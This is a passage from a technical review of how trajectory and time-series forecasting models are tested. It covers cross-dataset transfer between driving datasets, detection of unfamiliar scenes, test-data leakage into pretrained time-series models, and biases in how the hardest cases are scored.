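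One of their two explanations is that the longer past made the WOMD scenes too easy to be good training material. If a car begins to turn three seconds into a scene, a forecaster given 1.1 seconds of past has to predict the turn, but one given five seconds already has the first two seconds of the turn in its input.

To check this, they compared each target's movement with constant velocity:

$$d=\frac{(p_{\text{end}}-p_{\text{start}})\,R}{4.1\,|v_{\text{start}}|},$$

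where p is position, v is velocity, and the matrix R turns the axes to match the vehicle's heading. A vehicle that keeps its speed and direction has d = (1, 0). In WOMD, the values spread less widely when the forecast starts at 5 seconds than when it starts at 1.1. The longer past did therefore make the task easier, but the check doesn't include Argoverse 2, so it doesn't show which dataset is harder.

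The other explanation is noise. Positions in WOMD are less noisy, and a model that has learned to handle noisy data may do well on clean data more easily than a model trained on clean data does on noisy data. The researchers haven't tested this.

The gaps could also reflect harder scenes in Argoverse 2. Combining the two experiments allows a fairer comparison, between models trained on different datasets but tested on the same scenes. The next table, calculated from the figures above, shows how much higher minFDE was on each dataset's test scenes for the model trained on the other dataset than for the model trained on the same dataset.

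| Model | Argoverse 2 scenes, trained on WOMD | WOMD scenes, trained on Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| QCNet, all alike | +73% | +46% |
| Forecast-MAE, target first | +73% | +85% |
| EP, target first | +54% | +67% |
| EP, all alike | +30% | +43% |

By this comparison, WOMD was the better source for three of the four models. The exception was QCNet, which had a handicap when trained on WOMD. The researchers limited it to the 50 road users and 80 map elements nearest the recording car so that it would fit into memory.

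EP's transfer to WOMD also looked perfect only because the WOMD scenes were easy enough to offset the added error. EP's error on WOMD was 0.82 m after training on WOMD and 1.14 m after training on Argoverse 2, an increase of 39%.

The comparison is imperfect because the training sets differ in size and the models trained on Argoverse 2 learned to predict six seconds ahead instead of 4.1. Still, the surprising result seems to come mostly from harder test scenes rather than a defect in WOMD as training data. EP still has an advantage, because its "all alike" version lost the least on both sets of scenes.

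### More datasets, and cities within one

Feng and colleagues found in 2024 that WOMD was the best of the three training datasets they tested. They trained MTR on all the available data, and AutoBot on 30,000 random examples from each dataset to remove the effect of dataset size. The table gives brier-minFDE on nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and WOMD, in that order.

| Training data | MTR, all data | AutoBot, 30,000 per dataset |
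|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 2.86 / 4.50 / 7.38 | 3.38 / 4.48 / 6.88 |
| Argoverse 2 | 3.72 / 2.08 / 4.68 | 4.67 / 2.90 / 5.07 |
| WOMD | 3.10 / 3.63 / 2.13 | 4.42 / 4.04 / 3.22 |
| All three | 2.27 / 1.99 / 2.13 | 3.25 / 2.80 / 3.13 |

With equal amounts of data, training on WOMD instead of Argoverse 2 raised AutoBot's error on Argoverse 2 scenes by 39%. Training on Argoverse 2 instead of WOMD raised its error on WOMD scenes by 57%. These results agree with the recalculated results for EP, even though the models, history lengths and error measures differ.

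Feng and colleagues attribute WOMD's advantage to its variety, since it has about twice the share of turns. Size also matters, as AutoBot's error on nuScenes fell from 4.42 when trained on 30,000 WOMD paths to 3.73 when trained on all 1.8 million.

Annotation errors and other differences between datasets could partly explain these failures. To avoid these differences, the researchers also trained AutoBot on 10,000 examples from each of three cities in a single dataset, nuPlan.

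| Training city | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The model trained in Singapore did worst on average, which the researchers expected because people drive on the left there. The Boston model had an error of 4.1 in Pittsburgh, compared with 2.4 for a model trained in Pittsburgh. People drive on the right in both cities, so local habits or road layouts must also matter, although the experiment doesn't show which.

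A much larger comparison followed in 2026. Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, trained a small version of QCNet on each of 24 datasets and tested it on the other 23, which gave 552 pairs. The datasets range from pedestrian recordings to drone footage of German motorways. The researchers wanted to predict which pairs would work without training a forecaster for each. They trained a separate network on all the datasets to summarise each road user in 32 numbers, and fitted a multidimensional bell curve to each dataset's summaries. They then calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence

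$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\int q(z)\,\log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\,dz,$$

where q is the curve for the test dataset and p the curve for the training dataset. The divergence is large when many test cases lie where the training data have almost none.

It matters which dataset is used for training and which for testing. Suppose z is a single number, and two datasets have the same mean but standard deviations of 1 and 3. Training on the wide dataset and testing on the narrow one gives a divergence of 0.65, while the reverse gives 2.90. The researchers obtained a divergence of 358 for training on WOMD and testing on nuScenes, and 36,602 for the reverse. The UniTraj results have the same asymmetry. MTR's error on nuScenes was only 8% higher after training on WOMD than after training on nuScenes, but its error on WOMD was 3.5 times as high after training on nuScenes as after training on WOMD.

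Over all 552 pairs, the rank correlation between divergence and error was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for the ratio of the datasets' average speeds. Some of this correlation comes from obvious cases, such as a model trained on pedestrians failing on a motorway. The researchers also used the raw error on the test dataset, which partly reflects how hard that dataset is for any model. The divergence is therefore a reasonable guide to which sources to avoid, but there is less evidence that it can rank similar city datasets.

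Researchers have continued to test transfer between pairs of datasets. *COTTA* (2026) describes transfer from Argoverse 2 to 20,739 scenes from two South Korean cities, and includes a model trained from scratch on the Korean data. This allows a comparison of models on the same scenes, which the gap between one model's scores on the two datasets doesn't provide. *MoCAR* (2026) tests a model on the original Argoverse after training it on the successor, Argoverse 2, a smaller change than the one in *COTTA*. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) bases the claim in its title on a "surprise" score from a network that models driving scenes. A lower surprise score on new scenes doesn't necessarily mean more accurate forecasts.

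### Scoring uncertainty as well as error

The vehicle part of Shifts, a dataset by Malinin and colleagues, changes the place and weather between training and testing, but all its recordings come from one company's self-driving cars. They cover six places in Russia, Israel and the United States, and each scene has five seconds of past and five of future. According to *Forecasting the Past*, the training set has 388,406 scenes. The test set has 36,804 and includes two cities absent from training, Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv, as well as rain, sleet and snow.

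Malinin and colleagues assume that no training set can cover every situation, so a model should also produce a high uncertainty estimate when its forecast is likely to be wrong. An automated car could then hand control to a person. To score accuracy and uncertainty together, they use a retention curve. They replace the model's forecasts with the true futures one at a time, from most to least uncertain, and recalculate the average error after each replacement.

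Suppose a model's errors on four scenes are 1, 1, 2 and 8 m, an average of 3 m, and we replace its forecasts with the true outcomes one at a time, most uncertain first. If the most uncertain forecasts have the largest errors, the average error falls to 1 m after the first replacement, then to 0.5, 0.25 and 0 m. If the order is reversed, it falls to 2.75, 2.5, 2 and 0 m. The area under the curve of average error against the fraction of forecasts replaced is about 0.8 m in the first case and 2.2 m in the second, although the model's forecasts are the same.

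Lower areas are better, but a single area doesn't show why a model did well. Halving every error in the badly ordered example would reduce its area to 1.1 without improving the uncertainty estimates.

For their baselines, the researchers trained several models on the same data and measured uncertainty by how much the models' forecasts disagreed. They argue that each model learns different spurious cues, so averaging the forecasts partly cancels the cues' effects. Disagreement is less useful when all the models share a cue, because they can then make the same wrong forecast.

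### Detecting unfamiliar scenes without the future

A detector in a moving car can't use the forecast error straight away, because the future hasn't happened yet. The method in *Forecasting the Past* gets around this by using the part of the future that has already become the past:

1. Split the target's observed path into an earlier and a later half.
2. Give the earlier half to the part of the trained forecaster that turns inputs into an internal representation, without changing its parameters.
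3. Use a small added network to predict the later half from that representation.
4. Compare this prediction with what happened, and calculate how strongly the loss depends on the values entering the added network's last layer.

The score is the size of this gradient,

$$S=\lVert\nabla_{h}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{past}}\rVert_2,$$

where h stands for those values and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the added network gave to the true later half. A large gradient means that a small change in h would reduce the loss considerably. The calculation takes about 3 to 4 milliseconds and leaves the original forecasts as they were.

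The researchers report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen shifted scene gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives 50%. On Shifts, their method reached 71.0%, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method and 51% to 53% for the dataset creators' baselines.

They also removed whole groups of manoeuvres from the training data of the original Argoverse and tested whether the score could pick them out.

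| Removed from training | Best of three standard detectors | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|
| Right turns | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Left turns | 55.2% | 70.3% |
| Paths with a top speed above the median | 70.8% | 79.2% |

An AUROC of 71% is well above chance but too low for reliable detection. If the scores of familiar and shifted scenes followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar scenes would flag only about 19% of the shifted ones.

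A more serious problem with the Argoverse results is that scenes with the removed manoeuvres often had smaller gradients than familiar ones, the opposite of the Shifts result. The scores can still separate the two groups, but anyone using the detector would have to know in advance whether a high or a low score indicates an unfamiliar scene. The researchers suspect that training didn't converge after they removed so much data, and the results varied more between runs than on Shifts. The speed test removed about half of the paths, so it is also a poor model of a rare behaviour.

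It is unclear what the gradient measures. The loss was almost useless on Shifts, with an AUROC of 51%, which is odd if the added network predicts unfamiliar movement badly. One possible explanation is the spread that the network predicts around each path. For a bell curve with standard deviation σ and an error of e, the loss is e²/(2σ²) + log σ plus a constant, and its gradient with respect to the mean has size e/σ². If the error equals the predicted spread, the gradient is 1/σ. It is then ten times as large for a spread of 0.1 m as for 1 m, even though the predicted spread matches the error in both cases. The score might therefore depend partly on how predictable the traffic is, and not only on whether it is familiar.

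The AUROC also measures only how well a score separates new places and weather from old ones. To find out whether the gradient score could identify a car's unreliable forecasts, researchers would need to compare it with the forecast errors.

They tested it in a driving simulator, where the task was to recognise collisions one second before impact. At a junction, its AUROC was 96.1%, compared with 67.9% for the best alternative. Simulated traffic is much more uniform than real traffic, so this result may not hold on real roads.

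If a short delay is acceptable, a car can use real forecast errors. Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, compare each forecast with what the other vehicle then does, and keep a running total:

$$W_t=\max\!\Big(0,\;W_{t-1}+\log\frac{g(\epsilon_t)}{f(\epsilon_t)}\Big).$$

Here εₜ is the latest error, f is the distribution of errors in familiar scenes, and g is the distribution after a shift. Errors typical of familiar scenes lower the total towards zero, and those typical of shifted scenes raise it. The alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold, so a single bad forecast won't necessarily trigger it.

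A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. For one forecaster on city traffic, the total rose by an average of about 0.2 per observation after a shift. Under the standard theory, a threshold of 6.9 gives at most one false alarm per 1,000 observations on average, so detection would take roughly 34 observations at that rate. This estimate assumes independent errors, but errors in successive forecasts of the same vehicle tend to be correlated.

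The method also requires some idea of the errors after a shift, although Guo and colleagues give a version that needs only a minimum size for the increase in error. They created their shifts by slightly altering one past position of a nearby vehicle, a much narrower change than moving to a new city.

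## Checking that a pretrained model has not already seen the test data

In the cross-dataset driving tests, researchers trained the forecasters themselves, so they knew which scenes each one had been trained on. People who use a time-series foundation model rarely know which data it was trained on. A time series is a sequence of measurements at regular intervals, such as a shop's daily sales or a town's hourly electricity demand. Developers pretrain one large model on a huge collection of series from many fields. Users then give it the recent history of a new series, and it predicts the next values without further training, which is called zero-shot forecasting. Well-known models of this kind include Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai.

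A low zero-shot error on unusual data could mean that the model generalises well, or that its pretraining data contained the answers. Whether a test case is out of distribution depends on the training distribution p(x, y), and developers often disclose only a summary of the training data.

### Two ways for the answers to leak

Direct leakage means that the test series itself was in the pretraining data. This can be hard to notice, because people rename, rescale and redistribute datasets. For example, *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Elecdemand dataset is a subset of Australian Electricity Demand with the values divided by 1,000. A copy at another resolution also leaks the test data. A day's electricity demand is the sum of 24 hourly values, so a model trained on the hourly series has seen everything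 in the daily one. *It's TIME* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark, adds that copied series are hard to spot by eye because numbers lack the obvious meaning of text.

In indirect leakage, the test series is new, but the pretraining data include related series from the same period. Suppose two shops have panic buying in week 10, and a lockdown begins in week 11. Shop A's sales may be in the pretraining data. Shop B's are not, and researchers use them to test forecasts that start from the end of week 10.

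| | Week 9 | Week 10 | Week 11 | Week 12 | Week 13 | Week 14 | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A's sales | 100 | 150 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | – |
| Shop B's sales | 200 | 300 | 50 | 40 | 70 | 80 | – |
| Forecast for B, pretraining data end in week 10 | – | – | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 140 |
| Forecast for B, pretraining data include A's weeks 11–14 | – | – | 40 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 5 |

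The second model learned from shop A what followed the rush and scaled it up to shop B's size. It never trained on shop B's sales, so a search for duplicate series would find nothing. But nobody forecasting in week 10 could have had shop A's sales for week 11, so the error of 5 doesn't show how accurate the model would have been at the time. If the test were a second lockdown a year later, learning from shop A would be legitimate.

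### How common the leaks are, and how much they help

Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 models published at leading machine-learning venues up to January 2026. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6% had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models. For example, Lag-Llama and Timer were pretrained on Australian Electricity Demand, while Chronos and TimesFM were tested on it zero-shot. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but the dataset can't be used to compare all four models fairly.

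There is less evidence on how much direct leakage lowers the error. The paper introducing GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark, compares a version of Moirai whose pretraining data included about 0.1% of the test data with a version pretrained on data with no overlap. On five-minute traffic data from Seattle, at a medium forecast length, the largest model's average percentage error was 33% with the leak and 85% without it. The smallest model's was 75% with the leak and 77% without it, perhaps because it had less capacity to memorise. On a taxi dataset, however, the models with the leak did worse at the same forecast length. The two versions also differed in the rest of their training data, so the leak may not explain the whole difference. Meyer and colleagues calculate average effects from these results, but their table repeats some figures for two different datasets, which makes the averages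 unreliable.

For indirect leakage, they cite an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on public transport in Madrid, in which two models forecast metro use without having trained on metro data. The model that had trained on bus, road and train traffic from the test period had an average error of 248, compared with 439 for the model whose training data ended before that period.

Nearly all the Madrid training series were closely related to the test series, which isn't true of a foundation model. Meyer and colleagues therefore trained a small network from scratch on 484 series, only seven of which were stock indices, and tested it on the S&P 500 during the 2020 COVID crash. They trained one version on stock data ending in December 2019 and another on stock data that continued through 2020. Up to 1 May, the average error over ten runs was 217 points for the first version and 190 for the second. The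 second version did better in eight of those runs. For the rest of the test period, the average errors were almost equal. The researchers expect larger models to benefit more from such leaks, but acknowledge that nobody has measured the effect in real foundation models.

They propose that developers should be free to train on anything, and that benchmark designers should be responsible for supplying data that no model could have seen. If the training data of model m end at time Tₘ, every test observation must come from a time t with

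$$t>\max_m T_m.$$

This prevents both leaks, because none of the models can have trained on the test outcomes or on anything else that happened at the same time.

### Auditing a zero-shot claim

"Zero-shot" means only that nobody adjusted the model's parameters to the test series. *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit that first identifies the source of the model's knowledge, which may be a general language model, pretraining on time series, or series that the model looks up when it makes the forecast. The audit then covers how the task is presented to the model, what kind of forecast is scored, what information the model receives at forecast time, and how much computation it uses.

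Kong and colleagues applied the audit to published descriptions of three systems, without running them or measuring any leakage. LLMTime gives a language model the past values as text, Chronos relies on time-series pretraining, and TimeRAF retrieves similar series from an external store. All three count as zero-shot, but TimeRAF has information at forecast time that the others lack, so its scores would not be directly comparable with theirs. The audit's questions cover leaks that a check of the pretraining series would miss. For example, a retrieval store containing shop A's sales for week 11 would reveal the lockdown, and a language model could have learned about it from news articles.

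Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *TSFMAudit*, tried to detect leakage from a model's behaviour. They trained each model a little further on the suspect dataset and calculated

$$a=\frac{\text{relative fall in the loss}}{\text{distance the parameters moved}}.$$

A model that has already seen the data should improve quickly when trained on it again, with little change to its parameters. The same pattern can appear when the dataset is easy, so the study compared the result with those of four reference models that had not been pretrained on time series.

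The best version of this method had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of leaked datasets it catches and the share of clean ones it clears) of 60%, where guessing gives 50%. Using the model's initial error alone gave 53%, since a smooth seasonal series is easy to forecast even for a model that has never seen it. The method also judged 97% of cases from the TIME benchmark to be clean. Li and colleagues treat all of these cases as clean because TIME was assembled after the models' release. But a detector that rarely flags a leak will always do well on clean data. If the method clears 97% of clean datasets, a balanced accuracy of 60% means that it catches only about 23% of leaked ones.

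### What the main benchmarks do

Most benchmarks therefore rely on developers to report overlaps. GIFT-Eval provides a pretraining collection of about 230 billion values that is separate from its test data, but developers can train on other data and must disclose what they used. In *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, developers must report whether they trained on any part of a test dataset at the same resolution. If they did, the benchmark replaces the model's score on that task with the score of an older model, Chronos-Bolt. Reported overlap ranges from none for Chronos-2 to 28% of tasks for Moirai-2.0. Leaving out Moirai-2.0 and the ten tasks that overlap with any other model's training data doesn't change the ranking of the remaining models.

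This system doesn't count copies at other resolutions as leaks, although Meyer and colleagues argue that it should. It also doesn't cover related series from the same period, so it can't detect indirect leakage. Shchur and colleagues accept that only hidden test data or forecasts of the real future would remove leakage entirely, but they object that hidden data don't show developers where their model fails and that waiting for the real outcomes can take months.

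### Testing on data recorded after release

*TS-Arena* (2025) describes a live platform for forecasts of electricity prices, demand and generation. Participants receive the history up to the present and must submit their forecasts before the next value exists, so they have less than 15 minutes for quarter-hourly data. The platform also stores the data as they stood at each moment, so researchers can later check what information a model had.

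A simpler test uses data that already exist but are newer than the model. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a study of the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity, made its main forecasts this way, after the outcomes were known. It explains that this design guarantees only that the outcomes came after the models' release. Researchers could still choose settings that happen to suit those outcomes, unless they fix their choices in advance.

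Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, used this design to test six pretrained models and seven simpler ones on forecasts starting on 1 January 2026. The test depends on their statement that every model was public by then. Pretrained models did best on five of seven groups of series, covering Wikipedia page views, weather and air quality. On Danish electricity data, a classical method ranked first, although several pretrained models were statistically indistinguishable from it. On exchange rates, no method was detectably better than repeating past values.

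The largest advantage was on weekly Wikipedia page views, where the error was 28% below the best classical method's. TimesFM had trained mostly on Wikipedia page views, about 100 billion values up to late 2023. To check whether this mattered, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six pretrained models on every series. The TimesFM models ranked above the Chronos models by an average of 0.53 places on Wikipedia and 0.09 places elsewhere. All the models forecast the same series, so the larger gap on Wikipedia can't be because page views are easier to forecast in general. The effect is small, and TimesFM's design might suit page views for some other reason. Even so, a series from 2026 can be unseen and still closely resemble the training data.

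### Rare events and abrupt changes

Tests on new data have so far given only limited evidence about rare events. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight pretrained models on ten live data streams in June 2026 and plotted some of the forecasts. When air pollution rose sharply, several models predicted the later part of the rise but underestimated its start. When the flow of the Potomac River fell quickly, all the models highlighted in the paper reacted too slowly. The models often made the same mistake at the same time, so agreement between them does not guarantee that a forecast is right.

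These are a few selected examples, and the study has no separate score for abrupt changes. The histories may also have contained no sign of the coming changes. Comparing these models with one that also received rainfall or wind forecasts would help show whether they failed to use available information.

Wen and colleagues also report that Moirai-2.0 had the best CRPS in live testing, while Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, which lead the static benchmarks, ranked at the bottom of the pretrained models. They attribute the two models' low ranking to poor robustness when the data change. The scoring may also contribute, because the benchmark treats a forecast without a range as certain, which CRPS penalises. Both models did well on point error in the same test, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that the models' predicted ranges were about as good as Moirai-2.0's. The two models were again among the leaders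 in later weekly rankings from Wen and colleagues.

Predicted ranges matter most when something unusual happens. In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's test, every pretrained model's 80% ranges contained less than 80% of outcomes on average, and Moirai-2.0's contained only 71%. Someone using these ranges to decide how much reserve power to keep would run short more often than expected. The researchers also suggest that pretrained models have a larger advantage on spiky air-quality data than on smooth weather data, but the advantages were nearly equal, at 12.6% for air quality and 12.5% for weather.

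New data also take a long time to include rare events. An event that happens once in ten years has less than a 1% chance of occurring in any one month. *Impermanent* (2026), a live benchmark based on GitHub activity, scores forecasts continuously to study changes over time, so it should eventually include more rare events.

### A procedure for establishing that a case is unseen

1. Record the exact version of every model in the comparison and the date its developers released it. Use a fixed copy, because the provider of an online model may update it.
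2. Take test outcomes only from after the latest of these dates. A release date is a safe substitute for an undisclosed end of training.
3. Check what each model receives at forecast time. Retrieved series, additional inputs and later corrections to the data must not contain information from after the forecast begins.
4. Register the forecasts before the outcomes exist. If that isn't possible, fix the choice of models, settings and error measures before looking at the results.
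5. To test on a past event, such as the 2020 crash, train a model from scratch on data that all end before the event. If this is too expensive, search the pretraining data for the same values at any scale or resolution, and for related series from the same period. If the developer hasn't disclosed the data, assume that the model has seen the event.
6. List the kinds of series in the pretraining data, and report results separately for familiar and unfamiliar kinds.

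If the release dates are correct, the first four steps rule out training on the outcome or on anything that happened at the same time, but they can't rule out training on similar events. A model released in 2026 may well have learned from the lockdowns of 2020. If it forecast a new lockdown well, that would show that it can apply what it learned from past lockdowns, but not that it can forecast a kind of event missing from its training data. To test that, researchers would have to remove all such events from the training data and retrain the model, as they did with strong cyclones.

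## Scoring the hardest cases in driving forecasts

Even in a test set that is new to every model, rare cases hardly affect the average error, so researchers score them separately. Papers on motion forecasting usually report the error on the hardest 1% to 5% of cases. The result depends heavily on how the researchers choose those cases.

### Four measures on ten cases

Let $e_i^m$ be the error of model m on case i, and let $H_r$ be the k% of cases on which a reference model r has its largest errors. The tail error of m is then

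$$\frac{1}{|H_r|}\sum_{i\in H_r} e_i^m.$$

Makansi and colleagues used a Kalman filter as the reference, as did *AMEND* (Mercurius, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2024). *FEND* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used the forecaster it aimed to improve, arguing that a trained network's errors are a better guide to which cases other networks forecast poorly. Researchers can also use each model as its own reference (r = m), so that its score comes from its own worst cases.

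Value-at-risk is a quantile of a model's own errors. Mercurius and colleagues define it as

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha=\inf\{e\in E:\;P(E\ge e)\le 1-\alpha\},$$

where E stands for the model's errors. With their α of 0.97, it is the error at which the worst 3% of cases begin. A threshold measure works the other way round. Researchers fix an error, such as 5 m, and count the share of cases above it. The miss rate is a measure of this kind.

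The errors below are invented, in metres. The new model is meant to replace the old one.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 14 | 5 | 8 | 20 |
| Old model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| New model | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |

| Measure | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
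| Average over all cases | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Worst 20% for the Kalman filter (7, 10) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Worst 20% for the old model (9, 10) | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Worst 20% for the new model (5, 10) | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Each model's own worst 20% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Value-at-risk, α = 0.8 | 7 | 7 |
| Share of cases above 5 m | 20% | 20% |

The two models have the same set of error values, but on partly different cases. The new model does well on case 9 and fails on case 5. If the hardest cases are selected by the old model's errors, the new model seems to cut the tail error by 27%, because the selection includes case 9 but not case 5. Selecting them by the new model's errors makes the old model look better instead.

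Value-at-risk and the threshold measure don't reflect how large the worst errors are. If the new model's error on case 10 were 30 m instead of 8 m, the average over its own worst 20% would rise to 18.5 m, but the last two rows of the table would stay the same. A threshold can also be too low to isolate the worst cases. With the usual 2 m threshold, the lowest miss rate that *SAIL* reports for six-second forecasts on nuScenes is 50%.

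### Why a reference model does badly on its own list

A model's error on a case depends partly on how difficult the case is and partly on chance, such as the random weights from which training started. The cases with the largest errors tend to be those where chance also raised the error. Chance won't necessarily raise a second model's error on the same cases, so the second model will do better on them even if it is no better overall.

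To see how large this selection effect can be, suppose the errors of the reference model and of an identical model trained afresh are

$$e=\mu+d+n,\qquad e'=\mu+d+n'.$$

Here μ is the average error, d the difficulty of the case, and n and n′ the luck of each model. We assume that d, n and n′ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variances. The worst 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the reference model's error on its own list exceeds μ by that much. Difficulty and luck have equal variances, so on average each accounts for half of this excess. The new model shares only the difficulty, so its average excess on the same list is 1.33 standard deviations.

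With an average error of 3 m and a standard deviation of 1 m, the tail error would fall by 24%, from 5.67 to 4.33 m. A paper could report this as progress on rare cases even though nothing had improved.

In general, the new model keeps a share of the excess equal to

$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(d)}{\operatorname{Var}(d)+\operatorname{Var}(n)}.$$

The assumptions are rough. Real errors can't be negative and have a longer tail than a normal distribution, and luck probably matters more in difficult scenes than on an empty road. The equal variances are just an example, so the size of the effect has to be estimated from data.

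*Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction* compares three forecasters on nuScenes, including on the tenth of cases where MTR did worst. The figures are final errors in metres for each model's most likely path.

| Model | All cases | MTR's worst 10% | Own worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 6.59 | 20.85 | 20.85 |
| Wayformer | 6.77 | 13.77 | 21.72 |
| AutoBot | 8.08 | 13.91 | 23.91 |

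AutoBot is the least accurate of the three models overall, but on MTR's worst cases its error is a third lower than MTR's. Selecting cases by MTR's error would produce this pattern on its own. Wayformer, whose average error is close to MTR's, has 49% of MTR's excess error on these cases, almost exactly the half in the calculation. The paper takes AutoBot's result as a sign that the models have different strengths, which may be partly true, since AutoBot follows the lanes less closely and does better on some sharp turns.

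The effect seems much smaller between versions of the same network. On ETH-UCY, Wang and colleagues ranked cases by the errors of their baseline, the modified Trajectron++. On the worst 1%, a version trained with reweighting had a minFDE only 3% lower than the baseline's. Unless reweighting made the hard cases worse, chance can explain only a few per cent of the baseline's excess error, so larger reductions in the same comparison are probably real. However, if both versions started from the same random weights, they may have shared some chance errors.

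The selection effect mainly distorts comparisons with the reference model. It doesn't favour either of two newer models trained independently of the reference model, so it doesn't distort the 8.5% advantage that Wang and colleagues report over the contrastive loss.

### Fairer rankings and their costs

Ranking by a Kalman filter avoids the effect because the filter isn't among the models being compared and doesn't learn from the training data. The drawback, as already mentioned, is that the filter's hard cases differ from a network's. In the ETH-UCY results from Mercurius and colleagues, the modified Trajectron++ had an average minFDE of 0.89 m on the filter's hardest 1% of cases, while every case in the network's own worst 3% had a minFDE of at least 1.18 m. The filter's list must therefore have left out many of the network's worst failures.

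Scoring on a fixed list of hard cases can also miss new failures elsewhere, as Mercurius and colleagues point out. In their test, adding the contrastive loss reduced the error on the filter's hardest 1% from 0.89 to 0.81 m, but value-at-risk, a measure of the network's own large errors, stayed at 1.18 m.

Scoring each model on its own worst cases counts bad luck against every model. *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models* uses this method, and *SAIL* adds it as a second test to reduce the bias from a single fixed baseline. But this scores the models on different cases. On the two datasets in the ensemble paper, about a third of the cases in each model's worst tenth were in neither of the other two models' worst tenths. A lower score therefore doesn't show which kinds of driving a model has become better at forecasting.

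Value-at-risk and threshold measures are fair in the same way and have the same drawback. They are most useful as a check on results from a fixed list of hard cases. For example, Park and colleagues used a pretrained forecaster to choose the hardest 1% of cases in WOMD. Retraining only the last part of QCNet on balanced data reduced its average error on these cases from 4.81 to 4.45 m. But value-at-risk at α = 0.999 stayed at 8.42 m, and the share of errors above 5 m rose from 0.42% to 0.43%. We would expect this if some large errors had moved to cases outside the list. On Argoverse 2, though, the same method improved all three measures.

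Researchers could train the reference model twice, using one copy to rank the cases and the other in the comparison. This would let them keep a common list without favouring new models. In the calculation above, the second copy and the new model would both have an excess of 1.33 standard deviations, so the apparent improvement would disappear. The method requires one extra training run, and the list would still depend on which cases that type of network predicts poorly.

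Mercurius and colleagues also divide the tail error by the average error, but this ratio can fall because ordinary forecasts get worse. In Wang and colleagues' ETH-UCY results, resampling reduced the ratio for the worst 1% from 7.9 to 4.6, mostly by raising the average error.

### Large errors that do no harm

Suppose a forecasting model predicts that a lorry on a motorway will pull away quickly, and the lorry ends up 15 m further ahead than predicted. The automated car is far behind and slower, so the error makes no difference. In town, the same model predicts that a pedestrian will stay on the kerb, but she steps 1 m into the road in front of the car. This error is one-fifteenth the size of the first but far more dangerous.

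Displacement error measures only distance. Whether an error is dangerous also depends on its direction, who else is nearby and what the automated car does in response. This is why MTR's final error could stay the same on SafeShift's risky scenes while its collision rate more than doubled.

*SAIL* measures how much the nuScenes cases with the largest forecast errors overlap with those with the highest collision risk. For the worst 5% by each measure, the shared cases make up 1.4% of all cases in either set, whereas two random sets of this size would overlap by about 2.6%. At 10%, 15% and 20%, the overlap is also close to chance, so on these figures large errors are almost useless for identifying high-risk cases.

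The risk measure may be partly responsible. For a target at position c with velocity v, and another road user j, it is

$$\max_{t,j}\frac{\big[-(c_j-c)\cdot(v_j-v)\big]_+}{\lVert c_j-c\rVert^2},$$

where the brackets turn negative values into zero. If the two are heading straight for each other, this is one divided by the time until they collide. But it doesn't check whether their paths would meet. Two cars that pass safely in neighbouring lanes, each at 15 m/s, score about 1.5 per second when one is 20 m ahead of the other and 3.5 m to the side, as if they would crash in 0.7 seconds. Ordinary oncoming traffic therefore counts as very risky although it is easy to forecast.

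### Comparing displacement with human judgement

People can recognise dangers that a formula misses. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used human judgement to evaluate planners, the programs that choose an automated car's path. They selected 151 scenes from WOD-E2E, excluding those where the future was obviously uncertain or the driver kept a constant velocity. Annotators saw the planner's path and the human driver's actual path, and answered whether the planner's path added a threat or said they were not sure.

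The researchers sorted the threats into 32 types based on California's driver handbook. AI agents proposed and checked the types, and people reviewed unclear cases. The researchers tested three planners: Poutine, RAP and their own VMA.

| Planner | Average error over 5 s (m) | No added threat | No added collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 | 35% | 83% |
| VMA | 2.46 | 47% | 84% |
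| RAP | 2.62 | 49% | 91% |

Planners with smaller displacement errors added threats more often, but this comparison covers only three planners, whose errors differ by just 7%. "Threat" here includes slow driving and pointless drifting within a lane as well as collisions. Poutine added some kind of threat in 65% of scenes but a collision threat in only 17%.

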